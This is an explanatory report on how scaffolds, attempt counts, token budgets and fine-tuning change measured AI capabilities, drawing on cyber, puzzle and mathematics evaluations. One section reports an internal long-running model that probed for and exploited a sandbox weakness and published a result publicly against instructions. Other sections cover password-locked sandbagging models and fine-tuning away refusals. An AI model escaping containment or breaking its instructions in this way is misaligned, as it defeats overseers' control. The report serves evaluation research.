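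De Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment, and their results are compatible with it. The safest reading is that OpenAI's warning about lower bounds was justified and that XBOW found signs of ability that the card's headline comparison had missed. XBOW did not show that the rating below High was wrong. Pattern Labs, the nearest thing to an independent check, found a modest gain over o3 and agreed that GPT-5 posed limited risk.

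### Claude Mythos Preview and smaller models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to a limited group because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's published examples included a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security. If older, publicly available models could already find such flaws, outsiders had underestimated those models.

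The security firm AISLE made that claim within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving the FreeBSD code to eight cheap models, most with openly available weights. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning in Anthropic's public account, while another classified the code as safe.

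The models had a lot of help. Fort isolated the one function that contained the flaw, explained what it did and pointed out that one of its values came from the network. Some prompts also included hints about the kind of error to consider. The models then answered in a single reply without tools. Human testers had therefore done much of the work that a scaffold would have to do to search a whole operating system. Fort acknowledges this and describes the scores as an upper bound on what the models would achieve on their own.

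A reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort ran both versions three times through most of the models. These models caught the real flaw every time, but three of them also called the repaired code vulnerable in every run. Only one model judged both versions correctly every time. A model that answers "vulnerable" to everything would have scored eight out of eight in the original test, so that score is weak evidence of ability.

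In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another security company, gave less help to five released models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It asked each model eight times to find the vulnerability in an entire source file. Only one of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD flaw named the right function as its main finding, and two did for the FreeBSD flaw. The difficulty lay largely in locating the flaw, since Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each recognised its type in all eight of their runs when Semgrep gave them only the relevant FreeBSD function.

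Semgrep's results don't establish what the released models could do in a good scaffold, because its prompts were simple and the models could not run code to test their ideas. According to Fort, Anthropic's own scaffold let Mythos test its hypotheses and checked them with a crash detector. Semgrep also has a commercial interest in its finding that narrowing down code before a model examines it works best, because it sells tools that do this.

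Critics and supporters partly argued from different evidence. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* says many sceptics cited AISLE's small-model tests, even though the models had been shown where to look and what to look for. In a reply to the same essay, Fort called those tests "toy experiments" and pointed to AISLE's full system instead. AISLE says this system found 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed in three security releases from September 2025 to April 2026. OpenSSL's public disclosures credit the company, so this is much better evidence that released models in an expert scaffold can find serious flaws. The evidence doesn't show how much the human experts contributed, and no developer had published a score to compare it with.

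Irregular's comparison of two generations of models is cleaner because it ran both on the same tests. The earlier GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, so Irregular credits the ability to the older model. None of this evidence shows that small models match Mythos at turning a flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that AISLE and a second report both left open the possibility that Mythos is better at this.

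### When a better scaffold makes little difference

If scaffolds matter this much, professional coding products should beat the simple programs many evaluators use. METR had heard that objection to its time-horizon estimates and tested it in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, and each company has tuned its coding agent for its own models.

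METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe asks the model for advice and several possible actions at each step, has it rate them, and carries out the best. METR resampled its results many times to test whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

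METR also checked whether its setup had put the commercial products at a disadvantage. It quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. It read failed runs and corrected cases in which the scoring program had rejected right answers because of stray spaces. It still found some poor behaviour, with GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finishing by offering further help to a user who did not exist. This may be because people normally use these products interactively, while METR's tasks run without human input.

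The test does not rule out a moderate effect. METR thought its versions of the two products were still rough and that better prompts might help. It also used the general GPT-5 model rather than the version OpenAI had made for Codex. METR was not worried about this because it thought the Codex version would probably at most double the time horizon, but a doubling would still matter to a developer whose model was close to a threshold.

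The result is compatible with Naptime and Palisade's experiment because the starting points differed. Meta's test gave the model no tools and no room to reason, and the original InterCode scaffold cut off most of what the model saw. METR's scaffolds already provided tools, feedback and a large budget, which left less room for improvement. A pre-release test that lacks those basics is likely to badly understate a model's capabilities, but replacing one competent scaffold with another may add little.

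### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows that even a working scaffold can severely hold a model back. Players get no instructions and must discover each game's rules and goal. The score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize uses a deliberately plain "Standard harness" so that models from different companies face the same conditions.

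OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled its developers because the model had completed far longer video games. They found that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew long, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the scaffold kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

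When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the context management that OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
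|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Testing models at their highest-capability settings, as OpenAI promised to do, would not have closed this gap if those settings covered only reasoning effort. The better score did not require more computation either, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

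Both figures are valid. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores on it. But 99.9% is the better estimate of Astra's capability, because the Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and preserves the model's earlier thinking in the way OpenAI trained it to use. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold that let it write and execute its own code, and treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

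Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in the outlet's own coverage. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

OpenAI says this was not the first time it had traced a surprisingly low public score to a scaffold that threw away the model's reasoning. It looked for the fault because the score seemed too low for the model.

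## More attempts and larger budgets

OpenAI tripled Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games while the model wrote fewer tokens. In other cases, a better score takes more computation. A tester can let the model attempt a task many times, or raise the inference budget so that each attempt runs longer. Users can do both with a released model, so any resulting improvement counts as part of the elicitation gap.

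### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, it fails all k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05, pass@k rises from 5% for one attempt to 64% for 20.

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and it usually rises more slowly with more attempts than this formula suggests. For example, a model could score 5% in one attempt on two benchmarks, one where every task has p = 0.05 and another where half the tasks have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0.

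| Attempts per task | Every task has p = 0.05 | Half have p = 0.1, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Extra attempts add little on tasks that the model has probably solved already, and nothing on tasks that it can't solve. The more the tasks vary in difficulty, the sooner the average success rate levels off. A tester who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which column applies, and has to run individual tasks repeatedly to find out.

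Repeated testing can still miss a rare success. If a model solves a task on 1% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times will see no success about 90% of the time, but a user who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one. OpenAI ran GPT-5 unaided 30 times on each of its simulated networks, and no run succeeded. If the true success rate on one of those networks had been 5%, 30 failures in a row would still have occurred about one time in five.

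The formula also assumes that attempts fail for independent reasons and that someone can recognise the successful one. Either assumption can be wrong. If every attempt fails because the model has no debugger, more attempts won't help much; in Naptime, one attempt with tools scored far higher than ten without them. A user can recognise a crashed program at once, but may not be able to pick the correct diagnosis out of ten.

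### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt showed in 2024 how much repeated sampling could improve an ordinary model's results. He used ARC-AGI, the first of ARC Prize's puzzle sets. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, when asked for the answers directly, solved 5% of a semi-private set of 100 puzzles and 9% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

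Greenblatt asked GPT-4o to write Python programs instead. For each puzzle, his system collected thousands of candidate programs, ran them on the example pairs and kept those that reproduced the examples best. It also had GPT-4o debug the most promising failures. The system solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles and 42% of the public ones.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the number of programs at 2,048 per puzzle and reports that each doubling of that number added about the same number of points to accuracy. Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% with an approach like this would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. That is nearly 16 more doublings, at about 2.7 points each.

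Greenblatt's gain depended on the example pairs as well as the number of attempts. The pairs gave his system an easy way to discard wrong programs. Many real tasks lack such a check, and the method needs a lot of work on the prompts. ARC Prize objected to treating such a search as intelligence, since a system that needs 100 guesses may only appear capable. It pointed out that brute-force search without AI could solve about half of ARC-AGI.

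The objection is strong if the question is whether GPT-4o understood the puzzles, but much weaker if the question is what someone could do with the model, because a person who wants a working exploit need not care how many attempts failed first. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a score can no longer describe an approach alone, only an approach with a given compute budget.

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

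Greenblatt put a great deal of effort into one model and one benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) used the same simple method to measure what a larger budget adds across 12 models and seven benchmarks. All five researchers work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models.

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six worked in a ReAct loop like METR's. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part, so it could keep working far beyond the length of text it can read at once.

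The model could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half the attempts, the scaffold marked each answer right or wrong, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. An attempt stopped early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each condition and compared scores at the budget typical of published tests with scores at their own, much larger limit.

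| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, in tokens | Study's budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
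| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain. Each has a spread of more than ten points around the average, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

Two of the gains are small because published software tests already use large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the small gains in the table, which starts from the top of the published range. Large starting budgets do not explain the HealthBench result, where a budget about 600 times the usual one added almost nothing.

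For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models tested were still improving at that limit, so even this budget was too small to show their best scores.

The differences may arise because a model uses extra tokens well when it can check its work. It can run code or test an exploit, but it has no comparable way to check itself in a medical conversation. The feedback experiment partly supports this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the score by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each was right and by 9.3 when it did not. But on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

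People with real expert questions seldom have an answer key, so the gains with feedback may be larger than users would get. Even without feedback, the study gave the model credit if any answer it submitted was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

They also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and six on Terminal-Bench. On HealthBench, where a longer attempt had barely helped, ten attempts raised the share of good answers from 50% to 78%. A tester who tried only one approach would have missed a large gain on at least one benchmark.

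Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. A high pass@k from short runs can therefore still understate a recent model's capabilities. Newer models also tended to pull further ahead at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. If developers test each new model with the same budget, the tests may understate capabilities by a growing amount.

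McFadyen and colleagues call their results "a conservative lower bound" on what this kind of spending can achieve. They used one general-purpose scaffold, did not adapt it to any benchmark, and left out more elaborate methods, such as using a checker to steer the search or branching from a promising point in an attempt. The weak gains on HealthBench might come from the scaffold or the grading rather than a limit in the models. However, the newer models may have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training, which would inflate their scores.

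### Hacking tasks and simulated networks

AISI had already found the effect in hacking tests with the security company Irregular. Until late 2025, agents tended to get stuck early, so evaluators lost little by stopping them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, as in Greenblatt's experiment.

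The longer runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing gets expensive because testers run many tasks several times with every new model. AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it had tested only hacking.

Those were narrow tasks, such as finding one flaw. AISI also builds simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In a test limited to 10 million, models would have got through some of the steps, but none would have completed the attack.

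A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first because the tokens a model needs grow with the time a person would need. Using its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI found that tasks that would take a person a minute need thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks need millions, and week-long tasks need billions, with considerable variation around that trend.

The token budget therefore affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the task length at which leading models succeed 80% of the time was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI has kept the smaller limit so that it can compare models on equal terms. According to AISI, by May 2026 Claude Mythos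 Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks even under that limit.

Some of the progress on AISI's networks came from a new model version rather than a larger budget. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model had yet completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

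The newer Mythos checkpoint then became the first model to complete both. This does not show that AISI had understated the earlier checkpoint, because the higher result came from a different one. McFadyen and colleagues used only the newer checkpoint, so their curve for Mythos Preview does not show whether AISI had done so either. The 30-million-token finding, by contrast, concerns the budget.

A single attempt could also have missed GPT-5.5's capability. If the model's true success rate was near the 20% that AISI observed, it would have failed a one-attempt test about four times out of five.

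### Five unsolved problems for $220,000

It is not fully clear how much different versions and set-ups affected the hacking scores. A mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI allows a cleaner comparison. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof.

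Nobody had solved the problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also had no internet access while it worked. Lean's checks leave little doubt about whether a solution is correct, but they make the task harder because a model that finds a valid argument still has to write it in Lean.

In the official test, each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch then gave the same version of Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, and it solved five problems at least once.

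| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in the official test and every other time it tried them. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so repeating the test at the old limit would probably not have produced one. Solving those three took longer runs and, in at least two cases, some luck.

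Epoch also ran at least two complete attempts at each of 56 of the remaining problems, 172 attempts in total, and none succeeded. Including the attempts in the table, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192, or about 7%. If its chance of success had been 7% on every problem, it should have solved about a dozen of them at least once. It solved five, because it nearly always succeeded on a few and nearly always failed on the rest. This calculation is rough because the budgets varied, but the result resembles the unequal benchmark in the first table.

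All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official test. The cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. Much of the extra money went to problems that Astra never solved, but Epoch could not have known in advance which ones those would be.

One of Epoch's runs, in which Astra accidentally received a larger budget than planned, shows how a budget can change a score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch measured spending at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Astra also solved problem 1 in that run, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed the solution from the official score because it exceeded the $300 limit. Under the higher limit, the same run would have scored three.

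Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that Astra's score is still 3%, since the later attempts did not follow the fixed procedure. That score is the right figure for comparing models, but the five problems Astra solved are a better lower bound on what it can do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, including Astra's five, many of them through a release of proofs by OpenAI. The solutions from outside Epoch are not evidence of Astra's score at $300.

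### What happens in long runs

A longer run gives a model more chances to recover from mistakes, but also more chances to do something its testers did not anticipate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős's. When staff began to use the model under monitoring, it failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

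Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so a test that ended after a few minutes would have recorded no breach. The model then published a result on a public site, although its instructions were to post it only on an internal channel.

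OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run went on. Some sequences of actions in long runs led to an outcome that nobody would have approved, but a test that judges one action at a time would pass them because each step looked acceptable by itself.

The account concerns behaviour during internal use, not an unexpected ability that users found in a publicly released model. Much of it is about propensity, since the model did things it had not been asked to do. It is also relevant to capability, because finding a weakness in a sandbox takes skill. OpenAI says that earlier models did not find such weaknesses because they gave up, so it is unclear how much of the difference was skill and how much was persistence.

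OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to stick to its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

### Matching what users would spend

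A tester has to spread a budget over many tasks, while a user may care about only one. Epoch allowed $300 for each Erdős problem, but someone who wanted to solve one problem could spend the whole $20,000 on it. At AISI's average of $10 per run, $10,000 would pay for about a thousand attempts against a single target. Developers are unlikely to run every task in a large test that many times.

Testers do not always need to match that spending. If a model's score stops rising well before the budget runs out, more tokens will probably add little with the same scaffold. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. The check can mislead because a time limit or poor scaffold can also make a score level off. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off on The Last Ones, apparently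 because the model lacked the ability, but a better scaffold might have taken it further.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high for very short runs, which seldom succeed. It falls as runs get longer, then rises again once the extra tokens go to attempts that are already lost. AISI recommends setting the budget at the lowest point to avoid wasted spending. That budget is sensible for measuring a model economically, but it does not show the most the model can do. An attacker who needs only one success, and values it highly, has reason to spend well past that point.

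If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the tester has to estimate how much higher it would go. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, which looks feasible because scores rise steadily with each doubling of the budget. But the gains can't continue indefinitely, and differences in difficulty between tasks suggest that they may stop without warning once the model has solved every task it can.

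The right budget also depends on what happens to the user when an attempt fails. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing. An intruder in a live network may get only a few attempts before the defenders respond, whereas AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. Ten attempts may therefore be more than a network intruder would get and far fewer than someone searching a downloaded program could make.

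As tokens become cheaper after a model's release, many more people can afford runs that only a well-funded group could at launch. A developer that sets its test budget by what attackers can pay on release day would need to repeat the test for as long as the model remains available.

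## Further training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while prompts, tools and larger budgets do not. In supervised fine-tuning, a trainer supplies questions with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies questions and a way to score answers. The model writes its own answers, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

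Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss because a language model first learns from text of every quality. The model may be able to write both good and bad programs, and a prompt brings out the good ones only if someone finds the right wording. Fine-tuning can push the model toward writing good programs without anyone finding that wording.

Enough training can also teach a model new capabilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) says that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a tester may ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but may not paste in a French dictionary. Long fine-tuning runs make it harder to tell whether a capability was brought out or taught, but someone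 who wants to misuse the model has no reason to care about the difference.

### Who can train a model

Whoever holds a model's weights controls all further training, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out in its study of defences against harmful fine-tuning. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, attackers are in much the same position as the developer's testers, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). An ordinary chat interface only exchanges text. Some developers also offer a service that fine-tunes a model on a customer's examples without sharing the weights, but the customer can use only the training methods the service supports.

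The safety of a closed model therefore depends partly on preventing theft. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have started saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Part of their case for releasing the models anyway is that extremists will not be able to steal the weights. If extremists did steal them, they could train the model in ways that its pre-release tests may not have covered.

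### METR's GPT-4 agents

In March 2024, METR tried to measure how much the work done after a model's main training run adds to its abilities. It had suggested that developers keep a safety margin for such gains and wanted a rough idea of their size.

It assembled 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a broken one and answering difficult science questions using the web. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

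METR built four agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and six on GPT-4. The GPT-4 series started with the base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and continued with the March and June 2023 releases. All three ran in a basic scaffold with a command line and Python.

METR then improved the scaffold around the same June release. It adopted OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. Finally, it added a reward model, which it made by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. At each step, the agent proposed eight actions and took the one the reward model rated highest.

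| GPT-4 agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Base model, basic scaffold | 5% (± 2) |
| June 2023 release, basic scaffold | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 release, all tools and reward model | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's training raised the score about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR's own eight-point gain was not statistically significant. Two open-source agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model, so a tester can easily lower a score by accident when choosing an agent program.

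METR concluded that evaluators should train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it. It tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's ability dramatically once a developer has done that training well, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

METR gave two reasons why its estimates might be too high. First, it had chosen tasks of a difficulty that would separate these particular agents, and had dropped some groups of tasks on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded. Second, it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and a better prompt would probably have raised the 5%.

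Other weaknesses could have made the estimates too low. OpenAI had probably optimised GPT-4 for ordinary tasks like these, so dangerous abilities might have more room for easy gains. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which allowed supervised training and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It put less effort into the GPT-3.5 agents, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two generations and so made the gains from elicitation look small by comparison.

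The 5% shows how badly a test of an unfinished model could mislead, but it was not a published pre-release result, so the experiment doesn't show that OpenAI had understated GPT-4. The 38% is weaker evidence about further training, because METR fine-tuned only the model that rated that agent's actions. That part of the experiment, like METR's later trial of Claude Code and Codex, mostly tested scaffolds, so it does not show how much fine-tuning for the tested tasks would add.

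### Abilities hidden on purpose

METR could not tell how much ability its best agent had left unused. Greenblatt and colleagues solved that problem by hiding a known ability in a model and then trying to recover it. They trained the model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Comparing scores with and without the password shows how much ability a tester without it would miss.

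Researchers used a password to lock models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. They then trained the locked models without using the password.

Supervised fine-tuning worked best. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries little information. With enough good demonstrations, the models came close to the scores they got with the password on every task except explaining errors in code.

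Training on one category of maths problem also restored performance on the others. Recovery generally carried over between subjects, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password. Training on a subject that had not been locked was much less effective.

When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often far below their hidden ability, and more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation published in 2024, in which Anthropic tried to draw out Claude 3's dangerous abilities in biology and hacking by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the newer model could do more than the older one, training on those demonstrations might not have revealed it.

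The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which is useful when nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers to reward.

*The Elicitation Game*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, tested a stronger lock based on circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce unwanted output. On multiple-choice questions, prompts alone recovered the hidden ability from both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models. Activation steering, in which a tester alters the numbers passing through the model while it runs, failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning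 unlocked the circuit-broken model. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access it requires, and its results suggest that combining techniques helps.

Later work has qualified the finding about steering. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a method that recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, matching fine-tuning. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to part of the model's internal state, whereas the new method sets that part to the value it takes when the model answers honestly. A smaller push has no visible effect because the lock holds until the value is close to the honest one.

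The method is less general than those percentages suggest. The part of the internal state that a tester must change depends on whether prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning created the lock. The tester also needs the weights, and anyone who has them can already fine-tune the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges this about its own similar methods.

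If a technique fails to recover a known ability in these experiments, a developer should not treat its failure on a real model as evidence that the model lacks an ability. A technique that succeeds in them may still fail on real models. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that an ability in a real model may be hidden by something more complicated than a password, and that it may be harder to trigger because nobody has trained the model to use it. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The researchers did not simulate a developer deliberately making a model resist fine-tuning.

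### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI had to judge what attackers could train the larger model to do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company would be unable to add safeguards or withdraw access after release. The standard version of the larger model scored below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High capability, but attackers could train it further.

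In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

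They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High.

The training substantially raised several biology scores, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of long questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained version outscored the human experts. The trained version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the others. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored close to it.

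The gain in hacking was small enough to be due to chance, and every version scored below o3. The standard model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too soon. Other techniques, including repeated sampling, added at most four points.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability available in open models but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI released the weights, partly because of these results.

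The conclusion that the release added little beyond existing open models is fairly well supported. OpenAI had not given the rival models the same training, so the comparison probably favored gpt-oss, and its lead was still small. It is less certain that nobody could train the model to reach High. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also warn against comparing each release only with existing open models, because a series of small steps could eventually reach a dangerous level.

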